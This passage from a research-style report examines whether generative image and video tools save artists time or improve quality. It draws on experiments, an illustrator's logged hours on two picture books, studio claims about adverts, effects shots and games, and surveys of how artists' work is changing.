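However, designers who used the tool to develop ideas tried about twice as many, and their finished advertisements were more original. The estimates for the two stages add up to a gain of roughly 1.6 points on a seven-point novelty scale. These designers resemble the director in the previous section who asks for twenty versions instead of ten. Their results were better, at least by that measure, but they spent about 11 minutes more, or 19 if they also had the tool for production.

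The designers who had the tool only for production fared worse. They made more revisions than designers without the tool, 16.3 compared with 13.0, and felt that the job departed further from their routine. The researchers attribute this to "expertise fixation", the tendency of experienced people to stick to familiar methods even when something else would work better.

A simpler explanation is that these designers had already settled on an idea, and then had to get a text-to-image tool to reproduce it and fix its mistakes. Those who had used the tool from the start had less of this trouble, since their extra 6.5 minutes in production could be due to chance. Demirer and colleagues' model of chained tasks predicts something similar, because switching between human and machine mid-job creates extra checking.

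Chen and colleagues found a time saving and these experiments didn't, perhaps in large part because Chen's artists could choose when, or whether, to use the tool. The designers were given it for a stage that someone else had picked. The work also differed, since an advertisement has to show a particular product, while a scene from a novel can be illustrated in many ways. Skill alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because artists with high and low scores on their first picture cut their time by similar amounts.

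### Timing newer tools

The Figma Make trial described earlier is the most useful timed test from 2026, although it covered app screens, not illustration. The result for professional designers depends on the statistical model. Stewart and colleagues estimate in one model that the tool saved them seven and a half minutes, or 17%, which is only just statistically significant. Another model puts the saving at three minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

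The designers finished the comment panel, the hardest task, 26% sooner with the tool. Many product managers couldn't complete that panel without the tool, which raised their completion rate by 38 percentage points. The tool helped both groups most with work that was difficult for them.

Waiting for images can reduce the time an illustrator saves. *Brief2Design* (2026) compares two AI design systems on a tightly specified task, which took users 13.8 minutes with one and 11.7 with the other. Nobody did the task without AI, so the test can't show whether either system saved time, but one participant complained that "the waiting time was longer than the working time". In an earlier experiment, *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), everyone had the same amount of time, and people with an image generator produced fewer ideas than those without one. The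 researchers suspected that this was partly due to slow generation and the time people spent scrolling through pictures and choosing among them.

For illustration, the timing evidence still comes from 2024 tools. If editing by typed instruction now makes late corrections quicker, quality should keep improving for longer as illustrators work on an image, and demanding clients should see larger savings. Repeating the Chinese experiment with a current tool could test this.

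### Are the pictures any better?

Judges often find AI-assisted work more original, but it is less clear that the work serves its purpose better. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people design social media advertisements for a research group at the University of Washington. Each person worked with ChatGPT's image generator and without AI, for 25 minutes each, in random order. Most were under 30, and the researchers recruited them largely through the university and did not specifically seek professionals.

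Five members of the research group acted as clients and rated all 105 designs without knowing which involved AI. Another 155 volunteers each rated ten. Both groups found the AI-assisted designs weirder, and more creative by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Only the volunteers found them more attractive. Designs made with and without AI scored almost exactly the same on usefulness, meaning how well the advertisement would perform or whether the rater would click on it. The clients liked the bright colours but complained of crowded layouts and illegible text. When the 36 participants chose their own best design, 17 picked one made with AI.

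Everyone had the same 25 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether AI saved time. Participants submitted an average of 1.47 designs with AI and 1.44 without, but the instructions asked for only one or two. The measure of usefulness is also limited, because raters predicted how people would respond to the advertisements and nobody ran them to count clicks.

Creative leaders describe a similar gap between speed and quality. AdNews' *AI is faster and cheaper but still produces average creative* (2026) reports on 197 interviews with creative leaders by D&AD, which gives design and advertising awards. The interviews suggested that AI had made creative work faster and cheaper, but that using it as a shortcut produced average results. These are opinions without timings, and Shutterstock Studios sponsored the report.

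Buyers of digital art don't seem to pay extra for AI-assisted work either. HKU Bulletin also describes a study of 415,906 digital paintings by 3,355 artists on a trading platform that requires them to disclose AI use. AI was associated with more creative subjects, but not with a more creative visual style or higher prices. The artist's reputation and a radically original style mattered most for price.

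### How much does skill still matter?

If anyone can get a good picture from a generator, buyers have less reason to hire an illustrator, however fast she is. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years of work in visual art, with 49 people without such experience. Everyone used the same image generator, with at most 30 words per attempt. They tried to copy four pictures as closely as possible, and then to make images as different as possible from four others.

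The artists did slightly better than the others at both tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their copies were about 0.03 closer to the originals, and their deliberately different images were about 0.02 further away. They were no better at choosing the best of four results, but the four were usually too alike for the choice to matter much. GPT-4o, a language model that wrote its own prompts for the same generator, matched the artists at copying and beat them on average at making different images. The best images in both tasks came from artists.

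This experiment doesn't measure time saved, because every participant used AI and had two minutes to write each prompt. It also left out nearly everything an illustrator does after typing a description. Participants couldn't sketch a composition or repaint a hand, and software scored the results by comparing images. Professionals' small advantage in writing 30-word prompts doesn't mean they have only a small advantage in producing a publishable book cover.

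The Chinese experiment did allow artists to work on the picture themselves, and there too the gap seemed to narrow. Among artists who used AI, the correlation between the first and second scores was 0.13, compared with 0.43 in the group that never had the tool. Chen and colleagues think this is because drawing technique matters less once a tool does much of the drawing. The weakest artists' work also improved the most on average, but the differences in improvement between skill levels weren't statistically significant.

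Ideas seem harder to replace than technique. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, adding a person's idea to an otherwise basic prompt raised an image generator's results nearly to the level of non-artists' work. An illustrator with good ideas may keep more of her advantage than one who relies mainly on polish.

### More pictures, and more similar ones?

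Boston University's *Eric Zhou, Dokyun Lee (2024). Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarises an early study of more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. Artists who adopted image generators posted about 25% more work, and viewers became about 50% more likely to mark a given picture as a favourite.

If those artists worked the same hours as before, 25% more pictures would mean 20% less time on each, close to the saving in the Chinese experiment. But the researchers counted pictures, not hours. The artists may have spent more time on a new hobby, or posted images they would once have left unfinished. Favourites measure what other users enjoy, which may differ from what a paying client wants.

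The same study found that the most original subjects became more original over time, while the average picture became less so. Visual style became less novel, both at its peak and on average. A follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), compared AI users with similar artists who hadn't adopted the tools. The AI users made many more pictures and so contributed more novel works in total, but a smaller share of their work was novel. The study found no creative benefit beyond the higher output.

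Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about variety. They report that similarity between pictures "does not decline" with AI and infer that diversity survived, but they would need to show that similarity didn't rise. Their method would also miss much of what an art director means by sameness, because it compared one-sentence captions that software wrote for the pictures. A rough ink drawing and a glossy digital painting might get the same caption if both showed a girl on a bridge. A hundred glossy paintings of different scenes would count as varied.

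## How long do finished books, films, adverts and games take with AI?

The experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, and nobody had to revise the work for a client. Finished productions take weeks or months and include revisions, but hardly anyone makes the same thing both with and without AI. Reported results range from an 85% time saving on a picture book to added time on an advert, which supposedly took more hours than filming it would have.

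### Two picture books by the same illustrator

The most detailed record comes from Cosei Kawa, an illustrator who teaches at Shizuoka University of Art and Culture in Japan. In *Beyond Generation*, he compares the hours he spent on two of his picture books, each with 15 illustrations. He drew *Carpe Diem* (2020) by hand. For *Golden Drops Opening the Sky* (2026), he generated drafts with Midjourney and retouched them himself. The hours come from his production notes and task logs, and leave out breaks and time spent just thinking.

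| Stage | By hand | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (rendering) | 1,203.6 | 1.2 | −99.9% |
| Completion | 603.3 | 235.3 | −61% |
| Everything else | 355.9 | 83.9 | −76% |
| Total | 2,162.8 | 320.4 | −85% |

On average, each picture and its share of the planning took 144 hours by hand and 21 with AI.

Faster rendering alone can't explain a saving of 85%. Illustration took up 56% of the hours for the first book, so a tool that rendered instantly and changed nothing else would have saved 56%. The other 29 or 30 percentage points came from completion and from stages such as the story, the storyboard and the layout. For example, Kawa used a language model, not an image generator, to help with the story outline, which took 7.8 hours instead of 41.2. He still spent 15.1 hours working out the concept.

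Kawa spent 235 hours on completion for the new book, 368 fewer than for *Carpe Diem*. Completion's share of the total hours rose from 28% to 73% only because the other stages shrank even more. Kawa describes the 235 hours as time "reinvested" in quality, even though completion took less time than before. He divides them as follows.

| Completion task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Making the style match from page to page | 72 |
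| Repairing continuity between scenes | 61 |
| Refining faces and expressions | 44 |
| Adjusting light and atmosphere | 28 |
| Filling in backgrounds and props | 18 |
| Removing small faults and matching textures | 12 |

Kawa insists that this was more than error correction. That seems fair for the faces and the light. But the first two tasks took 133 hours, more than half of the total, and much of that work was needed because the tool generates each picture separately. Brush texture and colour varied between pages, and objects or shadows in one scene didn't match those in the next. An illustrator who draws every page by hand also has to keep them consistent, but she does most of that while drawing.

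Before he started, Kawa forecast that the book would take about 637 hours, including 500 for completion, but it took half that. The software developers in Becker's experiment underestimated how long their work would take, so people who know their trade well can evidently misjudge AI's effect in either direction.

### How far can the 85% be trusted?

Kawa timed himself, designed the method he was testing, and knew which result would make the more interesting paper. The two books also tell different stories, and they came six years apart, so he may have become faster even without AI. But even if by 2026 he could have drawn *Golden Drops* by hand in 1,081 hours, half the time *Carpe Diem* took, using AI would still have saved 70% of that time. Only a very large bias could reverse the result.

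He also left out the time it took to build his software, which stores style settings, sends batches of prompts to Midjourney and files the results. If that took 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, the time saving on the first book falls to 39%. He wouldn't have to build the software again for a second book. An illustrator who can't program would have to use a simpler set-up or pay someone to build one.

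The hours may be incomplete in other ways. Kawa writes that he spent a lot of effort comparing candidate pictures, but he lists no stage for selection, and 1.2 hours allows less than five minutes per illustration. He may have logged the comparisons under another stage. His logs may also leave out other people's hours. He thanks a collaborator in the acknowledgements of *Beyond Generation* for "invaluable" help during the book's production, and a company supported the research.

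The tool also relied on about 200 of Kawa's earlier artworks as style references. These required no extra work from him because he had already made them, but a young illustrator has no such archive. She might get a book in somebody else's style, or spend longer making the generated pictures look like her own.

Kawa thinks the new book has subtler faces and richer backgrounds than the old one, but he reports no blind comparison by outside judges. He was also the author, so nobody else had to approve the pictures. The 85% saving is therefore a poor forecast for a commissioned illustrator, but it is strong evidence that AI can save a lot of time on a finished book.

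### An advert that took longer, according to its makers

In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released a 45-second AI-generated Christmas advert and withdrew it after widespread mockery online. In an AFP report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Melanie Bridge, who runs The Sweetshop, the company that produced the advert, says the hours "far exceeded a traditional shoot" and adds, "Ten people, five weeks, full-time". At 40 hours a week each, that is 2,000 hours, or about 44 hours for each second of film.

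PetaPixel's *Filmmakers Behind Hideous AI-Generated McDonald’s Ad Insist ‘AI Didn’t Make It’* quotes a second statement, a deleted post, which gives a longer schedule. According to the post, the team "hardly slept" for seven weeks, with up to ten specialists. Ten people would spend 2,800 hours over seven 40-hour weeks, or 4,200 hours over seven 60-hour weeks, but "up to ten" could mean that there were usually fewer. Some reports attributed the post to the directors, a duo called MAMA. They told PetaPixel that the words were Bridge's and that her team had finished the advert without their creative input. If so, both schedules come from the same person.

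Bridge was replying to people who thought the advert was lazy, so she had a good reason to stress the effort. Most makers of AI films have an incentive to play it down, because a tiny crew and a short schedule are good publicity. Neither kind of claim comes with a record of the hours worked.

She also didn't say how long the traditional shoot would have taken. Emlyn Davies of Bomper Studio, another production company, replied that ten people was a tiny number compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and choir who would have been in it. As an invented example, a shoot with 50 cast and crew for four 12-hour days, plus eight people for two 40-hour weeks of preparation and editing, would take 3,040 hours of work. The AI version would then have taken 34% fewer hours if Bridge's five weeks are right, and 38% more if ten people worked 60-hour weeks for seven weeks. Her comparison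 might also be true of her own company's staff but false once the actors and camera crew are included.

The post quoted by PetaPixel describes work that could account for so many hours. The team generated thousands of takes and trained add-ons to the image model. Then they corrected the lighting and physics, removed faults and combined the layers of each shot. The results still included morphed faces and an arm that seems to dissolve. McDonald's, however, attributed the withdrawal to the advert's gloomy message, saying that Christmas is a wonderful time for many customers. The company had presumably approved the pictures before release, so they met its standard even if they didn't meet the audience's.

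### Effects shots that productions couldn't afford

The most quoted figure for television is about a scene of a collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series. According to Netflix's *FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025), co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that a team using AI had completed the sequence ten times faster than was possible with traditional tools, and that the show couldn't have afforded it otherwise.

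Kevin Baillie, who heads the Netflix studio that made the shot, said in TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production* that the production had ten days left and had already committed its budget. His team estimated that the sequence would have cost about ten times as much with traditional effects, then made it with commercially available video models. The baseline is therefore an estimate, and it comes from a company that wanted to show investors what AI could do.

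A job finished ten times sooner may still take more than a tenth of the hours, because a studio with ten days left is likely to add people. If four artists would have needed 50 days and a team of ten did it in five, the schedule shrank by 90% but the work shrank by 75%, from 200 artist-days to 50. Neither Sarandos nor Baillie said how many hours the work took.

Viewers were also unlikely to notice flaws in the shot. According to Primetimer, it appears in a flashback montage in the sixth episode, where viewers see it briefly and don't have to recognise the building again.

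A year later, Sarandos claimed a much smaller speedup for a longer piece of work. *The American Experiment*, a documentary series, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports his claim that the production made this footage twice as fast as it could have with other available methods, and at half the cost. Seventeen minutes of crowds and battles are probably more typical than one collapsing building, so a factor of two is the better guide. But the figure comes from an executive on an earnings call, and he didn't describe the other methods.

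In both cases, it is unclear what would have happened without AI. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that some productions would have had to leave out key shots. On the call, Sarandos said this was true in many cases. Making such a shot with AI takes fewer hours than making it traditionally would have, but it adds to the total hours because the shot would otherwise have been dropped. Similarly, an animation studio says in shots' *Animators, AI, and the human artistry that will keep our industry alive* that AI helped it realise ideas that might have been too labour-intensive, while the work still required the same judgement from the team.

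Sarandos expects Netflix to put the savings into more programmes, according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). That could keep effects artists busy, as Cameron hopes, but the money might equally pay for programmes that need few effects, such as boxing matches.

### Ten people and eleven minutes of Don Quixote

One of the better-documented animated productions of 2026 is *La triste figura* ("The Sorrowful Figure"), an 11-minute short by the Madrid studio Contanimation about Don Quixote's charge at the windmills. According to Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026), it has 120 shots and took a team of three studio members and seven collaborators 12 weeks from storyboard to delivery.

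If all ten people worked full-time for 12 weeks, the film took 4,800 hours, or 436 per finished minute. That is almost certainly too high, since the two voice actors, for example, wouldn't have needed 12 weeks to record the dialogue for an 11-minute film. If the two directors worked full-time and the other eight people averaged two weeks each, the total was 1,600 hours, or 145 per minute. The makers haven't published their hours, so the true figure could be outside this range.

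In *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA*, Galán (2026) reports that an artist drew the storyboard by hand and the team prepared model sheets that fixed each character's clothes, proportions and expressions. The team then generated about 1,200 clips to get the 120 they used. Capes appeared on the wrong side, swords came out double, and the sails of the windmills lost their shape as they turned. The team also tried synthetic voices, but these had trouble with the drama and with Cervantes's vocabulary, so human actors played both parts.

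Ten clips per shot is fairly low. An animator interviewed by ASIFA-East, an animation society, says it often takes 20 to 30 attempts to get something usable. Even so, generating the clips probably took up little of the schedule. Kévin Mendiboure averaged four and a half minutes per generation on *Catacombs*, and at that rate 1,200 clips would take 90 hours. The rest of the time must have gone into the drawings, the sound, the editing and other work that a faster generator wouldn't shorten. The studio, Contanimation, mentions "an edit that takes longer than anyone expects" on its website.

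Magnific, whose software the team used, co-produced the film through its label Magnific Originals, so it benefits if making the film in 12 weeks with ten people looks impressive. The makers don't compare those figures with a conventional production.

The times that solo film-makers report differ even more. *How I turned a Romanian fairy tale into a 3D-style animated short*, a post in an online animation community, describes a five-minute film that one person made in about 16 hours, or just over three hours per finished minute. The McDonald's advert took more than 2,600 hours per finished minute, if its total was 2,000 hours. The film-maker admits that some shots have visible faults and that the characters don't always look the same. Spencer, in *How I Created a Self-Directed Animated Short While Maintaining Authorship*, reports taking roughly nine months to make a two-minute film, but doesn't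 say how many hours he worked.

A difference this large must come mostly from what these people were trying to make and when they considered it finished, since they could all use similar tools.

### Why Larian noticed little difference

Larian Studios makes large role-playing games, including *Baldur's Gate 3*. In December 2025, its chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that generative AI hadn't led to big gains in efficiency. According to Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made*, staff on the studio's next game, *Divinity*, were using AI to explore ideas, fill out presentations, develop concept art and write placeholder text. Vincke said that none of this material would be in the finished game.

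The remark about concept art caused an outcry, and he published a clarification the same day. Larian had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. The artists used AI to look for references and make rough compositions, which they replaced with original art. He did not take back the statement about efficiency. According to GamesRadar+, he said in the fuller transcript, "I don't actually think it accelerates things".

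Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this, given how Larian used the tools. Suppose looking for references and trying out compositions takes 10% of a concept artist's time, and AI halves that. Each concept artist saves 5% of their hours. Since concept artists make up 23 of the 72 artists, the art department saves 1.6%, which would be hard to notice without careful records. Some concept artists complain that generated references make their job harder, which would reduce the saving. Larian didn't use AI to render the art in the finished game, so we can learn almost nothing from Vincke's experience about the stage where Kawa saved the most time.

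His statement is also an impression, unsupported by any record of hours worked, and it covers text and presentations as well as pictures. But he made it before the backlash, while defending the use of AI, so he had little reason to play down its benefits.

In January 2026 Larian stopped using generative AI for concept art. Vincke said this was to remove any doubt about where the art came from, according to Windows Central. The studio would have found the tools harder to give up if they had been saving it a lot of time. It still hopes that AI elsewhere in development will help it finish games sooner, Gamereactor reports. Vincke would like *Divinity* to take three to four years instead of the six that *Baldur's Gate 3* took, according to Gamepressure's *Larian Studios CEO explains generative AI use in development of Divinity*.

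He also doubts that faster tools will shorten schedules. In *Larian Studios Boss Doesn't Think Gen AI Will Replace Game Creators*, Carcasole quotes him calling that expectation naive, because developers who can work faster will "just do more". Developers can always add more to a big game, such as another village in a role-playing game, whereas a picture book with 15 illustrations is finished when the fifteenth is done.

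### The cases side by side

| Case and claim | Who supplied the figure | Baseline | Stage sped up | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Golden Drops*, 85% fewer hours | Kawa, from his own logs | His hand-drawn book of 2020 | Mainly rendering, but also completion and planning | High in his own judgement |
| McDonald's advert, more hours than a shoot | Head of the production company | A shoot she didn't describe | Filming, replaced by generation and repair | Approved, released with visible faults, then withdrawn |
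| *El Eternauta*, ten times faster | Netflix executives | An estimate for traditional effects | One effects sequence | Good enough for a broadcast-quality series |
| *The American Experiment*, twice as fast | Netflix's co-chief executive | "Other available methods" | Effects such as crowds and battles | Used in the released series |
| *La triste figura*, 12 weeks with ten people | The makers' publicity | None | Animation of the shots | Complete short, free on YouTube |
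| *Divinity*, no big gains | Larian's chief executive | None | Early exploration and placeholders | AI material kept out of the game |

Only Kawa gives hours for both versions of anything. Netflix's executives compare schedules and costs, and Bridge compares hours but supplies only one side.

Averaging these results would make little sense, because companies and artists chose which projects to publicise. A studio that used an image generator on a film and saved only 10% of the time would have little reason to publicise it.

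### Brushes, simulations and cameras

Conventional methods differ greatly in the labour they need to produce a picture, which explains much of the variation. Kawa's hand-drawn illustrations took about 80 hours each to render, so a tool that does this in minutes can save a lot of time even if the retouching takes days. To make a building collapse by traditional means, effects artists spend many days modelling it, simulating how it breaks, lighting the dust and combining everything with the filmed street, all for a few seconds on screen.

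A live-action advert is different because the camera records a complete picture as fast as the actors can perform, and nobody has to correct the actors' arms or the direction of the snow. The shoot is expensive because it needs a large crew. An image generator can replace the crew, but the team then has to repair faces and physics that a camera would have recorded correctly. This makes Sweetshop's hours easier to believe, even if the comparison with a shoot is doubtful.

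The baseline also depends on which costs are included. The maker of the Romanian fairy tale first puts team-made 3D animation at $3,136 per finished minute, then raises the figure to about $10,000 by including salaries, taxes and profit margins. His own film cost about $400 a minute, so it was about eight or 25 times cheaper, depending on which figure is used.

### Control over the result

A tool saves more time when many different results are acceptable. Almost any convincing collapse would have worked for *El Eternauta*. Kawa could keep a good accident because he was free to change the composition or even the story to suit a generated picture. An advertising team has to satisfy the brand, the agency and the directors, and each of them may want a particular expression or camera angle.

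The animators and researchers who made Google's short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* knew that typed prompts would never give them the comic timing of a face or the exact framing of a shot, according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'*. The animators therefore made rough animation in their usual software, and an AI model turned it into finished pictures. This gives them precise control, but someone still has to do the animating, so the tool saves time only on the work that comes after it.

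Contanimation's hand-drawn storyboard and model sheets serve the same purpose. They add work at the start of a production and reduce the number of useless clips later. A solo film-maker who skips this preparation will finish sooner if he accepts whatever the tool produces.

### Consistency from one picture to the next

One good picture is much easier to get than 120 that match each other. Suppose a shot of Don Quixote is usable only if his cape, his sword and the windmill all match the previous shot, and the tool gets each of them right half the time. If the three are independent, one clip in eight will have all three right, so the team needs eight attempts on average, close to the ten that Contanimation needed. If the tool got each detail right nine times in ten, the average would fall to 1.4 attempts.

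Small improvements in consistency can therefore greatly reduce the number of clips that have to be generated, but generating clips is cheap anyway. The saving in human time is harder to predict, because somebody still has to look at every clip, and mistakes become harder to spot when they are rare. An editor will immediately notice a knight with two swords, but may not notice until the final edit that a scabbard changes sides between the fortieth shot and the ninetieth. Fixing it then means redoing finished work.

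The *El Eternauta* sequence avoided nearly all of this because it was so short. In the McDonald's advert, crowds, trams and skaters had to look right across a series of separate scenes, but no character had to stay consistent for long. The world in Kawa's book had to stay consistent for 15 pages, and he spent 133 hours matching styles and repairing continuity, which was 42% of the total time.

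## What do artists spend their time on once images can be generated?

Artists who use image generators spend less of their time drawing and more of it choosing among generated pictures and repairing the ones they keep. Many artists who never use the tools have new work too, because clients send them generated pictures to develop and some buyers want proof that a person drew what they paid for. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which show what kinds of work artists do but rarely how many hours each kind takes. A task can also take up a larger share of an artist's time without taking more hours, as completion did for Kawa.

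### Choosing and repairing

Writing a prompt is quick, but artists usually write more than one. *PromptMap* (2025) describes people who used image generators to develop ideas, such as ideas for a film. They found many of the results unsatisfactory, so they kept going back to earlier attempts. This became laborious as the attempts piled up, because the software showed every prompt and picture in one long list.

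*Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combines the findings of ten qualitative studies of people who make games. It found no evidence that AI could produce anything ready to go into a game without human revision. Artists usually got an acceptable picture by selecting from many, and backgrounds were harder to keep in a consistent style than characters. Time savings were most likely in early prototypes, which developers expect to throw away. Later in development, refining the material and fitting it into the game "reabsorb much of the time apparently saved upstream". Some art teams said that image generators saved them no time overall in producing usable background art. The ten studies date from 2025 or earlier, so images from current tools may need less repair.

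Retouching can also take less time. In a survey in Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), 58% of professional photographers in the US made substantial use of generative AI to remove background distractions, and 45% to retouch colour and tone. AI helps a photographer remove a few faults from a real picture, whereas an illustrator who starts with a generated picture has to repair faults that the tool introduced.

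Adobe concludes that creative work is moving from making first drafts towards selecting, directing, negotiating with clients and explaining how the work was made. The company sells image tools, and it surveyed people about how they used AI and felt about it instead of logging their hours. But the conclusion is plausible, since AI does little to speed up conversations with other people. Only 24% of the US creative professionals surveyed used it in reviews with collaborators.

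One creative director told Adobe about an extra task that AI tools had created for their team. The team brainstorms ideas for a client, then gives the same brief to an AI tool. If the tool comes up with any of the team's ideas, the team starts over because it no longer considers the idea original. The team will have to do this more often as the tools get better at brainstorming.

### Artists who don't use the tools

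*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. Of these, 88% never used image generators in their work. Turnaround times hadn't changed for 65% of respondents, while 33% reported shorter expected times.

At most 12% of the artists used image generators, so at least about 21% must have faced shorter deadlines without using them. The figure is approximate because respondents could skip questions. Clients who have seen a generator make a picture in ten seconds may expect all artists to work faster, including those who don't use one.

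The sample probably overstates how often artists refuse to use AI and how much it harms them. The first author, also a professional illustrator, recruited most of the artists by asking personal contacts to share a form on sites such as Bluesky and Instagram. The invitation said the survey was about effects on the workplace, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge can attract people with strong negative views. Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI. Most lived in North America or Europe, and none were paid.

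A survey of a very different sample produced very different results. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), who work at Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, surveyed 50 of its members for *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. Only one respondent said that AI supported no part of their creative process, while 27 said it supported 1 to 25%. Part of the difference arises because this survey asked about every kind of AI and included web developers. But the two groups also seem to have very different attitudes to the technology, so we can't use either survey to estimate how many artists in general use image generators.

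A shorter deadline doesn't mean fewer hours of work. If a book cover takes an illustrator 20 hours and the publisher shortens the deadline from three weeks to two, she still works 20 hours. She may have to work them in the evenings, or turn down another commission that would have overlapped.

Clients also change the work by sending artists generated images to start from. A 3D artist who doesn't use image generators told Jiang and colleagues about receiving such pictures from clients "that I had to springboard off". This leaves the artist less freedom at the brief and idea stages. In the survey, 45% of respondents encountered AI-generated images in their work every day.

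Employers apply pressure more directly. Artists whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs, while freelancers' clients more often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. One artist's former boss said employees who wanted a future at the company needed to embrace AI, even though every department that tried it had reported that it did some things much worse.

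Managers may be more enthusiastic because they use AI more themselves. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that in the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 47% of respondents in upper management used AI tools, compared with 29% in lower-level positions. These tools include chatbots, and a manager who finds that a chatbot speeds up reports could easily overestimate how much an image generator would speed up character design.

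### Why some concept artists dislike generated references

Concept artists work out what the characters, places and objects in a game should look like before other people build them. They usually start by exploring many rough possibilities. The website This Week in Videogames spoke to twelve concept artists, who all said image generators had made their work harder, even when the images served only as references. Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* summarises their accounts.

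The artists' main complaint is that a generated picture looks finished, so it settles the design before exploration has begun. Paul Scott Canavan, an art director, says that more and more clients generate something close to what they want and ask him to make "something like this". Clients then reject better ideas because they don't resemble the picture. Creative Bloq compares this to film music, where editors often cut a scene to borrowed music and directors get so used to it that they ask the composer for a copy.

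The artist may get attached to the picture too. Jack Kirby Crosby says that he has to do "a lot more work to sort of flush the system" after a client shows him a generated image. Other artists complain that clients haven't thought about what lies outside the frame or how a design looks from another angle. If a client sends a picture of a knight seen from the front, the concept artist still has to design the back for the 3D modeller, and match it to armour that nobody designed with a back in mind.

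Research on design offers some support for this explanation. Design fixation is the tendency to stick to preconceived ideas, and *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* cites an earlier experiment in which fixated participants produced less flexible and less original designs. *Inkspire* (2025) notes that polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches in past studies, although experiments with generative AI have given contradictory results. It proposes software that shows designers rougher, lower-resolution versions of the generated images.

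If clients reject sketches because they don't match a generated picture, the artist spends more hours on revisions. A client who saves money by generating the first picture may therefore add several days to the artist's work. This explanation comes from twelve interviews with artists, which are too few to show how common the problem is, and nobody timed the artists. Reporters may also have heard mainly from artists with complaints, though the explanation can be right even if those artists aren't typical.

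Some studios also have to use clients' generated pictures in the finished work. In an anonymous comment quoted by Creative Bloq, an artist at a low-cost animation studio in Southeast Asia says that half the work on one project went into making the client's assets look "less obviously AI". One comment is weak evidence, but the type of repair it describes had no equivalent before these tools.

### Artists who value a quick draft

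Other artists find that quick drafts save them work, especially when they generate the drafts themselves. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The group began with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, and ended with 13. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average attitude to using AI in creative work fell to 1.2 in 2022, rose to 8.1 in 2024 and slipped to 7.6 in 2025.

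One professional said in 2024 that he often gave the tool a general idea and used the rough sketch it produced to talk to the client, "so I don't need to draw it myself". This would probably annoy Canavan if the client had made the picture, but a painter who makes it can choose what to show and how finished it looks, and can throw it away if it suggests the wrong idea.

Visual designers interviewed for *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) also wanted quick generated drafts, so that they and the writers they worked with could agree on an idea early and go through fewer rounds of feedback. The writers wanted to generate pictures directly, but the designers wanted to control the prompts themselves. These were hopes for future tools, so they don't show that anyone has saved time this way.

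The Chinese painters also differed in which tasks they gave to AI. One drew the sketch by hand, let AI do the colouring, then corrected and fine-tuned the result. Another always did some parts, such as a character's face, entirely herself. A painter who divides the work like this saves less time than she could so that she can keep doing the parts that matter most to her.

The freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* describe larger savings. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a digital marketing agency, says the work "now takes much less time than it used to". Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, says AI can make a logo in 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days. The saving in working hours per logo is probably smaller than that, because a designer may spend most of those days waiting for the client or working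 on other jobs, and somebody still has to agree on the brief and check the logo.

Using AI for drafts can go from optional to required. A Chinese painter reported in 2024 that clients might ask why an artist hadn't used AI for concept sketches, because they assumed that everyone did. An artist who prefers to work out ideas in pencil then has to generate images anyway or explain why she hasn't.

### Proving that a person drew it

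Artists who avoid AI increasingly have to prove it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, one artist who had seen others face false accusations now records the making of most pieces. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a stop-motion animator, known on YouTube as Tiny Grandma, whose handmade film the site wrongly labelled as AI-generated. People are unreliable judges too, correctly identifying AI-generated and real images only about 62% of the time in an experiment with 12,500 participants.

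Some Chinese buyers and artists settle disputes over whether a picture was made with AI through a livestreamed drawing bet, called an *AI duidu*. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. The bets arose in a community that commissions anime-style characters, where buyers care about the human labour in a picture as well as how it looks.

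First, someone publicly accuses an artist of using AI. The two sides then agree on rules and often leave a stake with an intermediary, usually two to three times the artist's commission price. The artist has to draw something similar to the disputed picture on a livestream, often on a topic that the accuser reveals only after the stream has started. Viewers who qualify as experienced artists or buyers vote on whether she used AI for the original. In one case, 252 of 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

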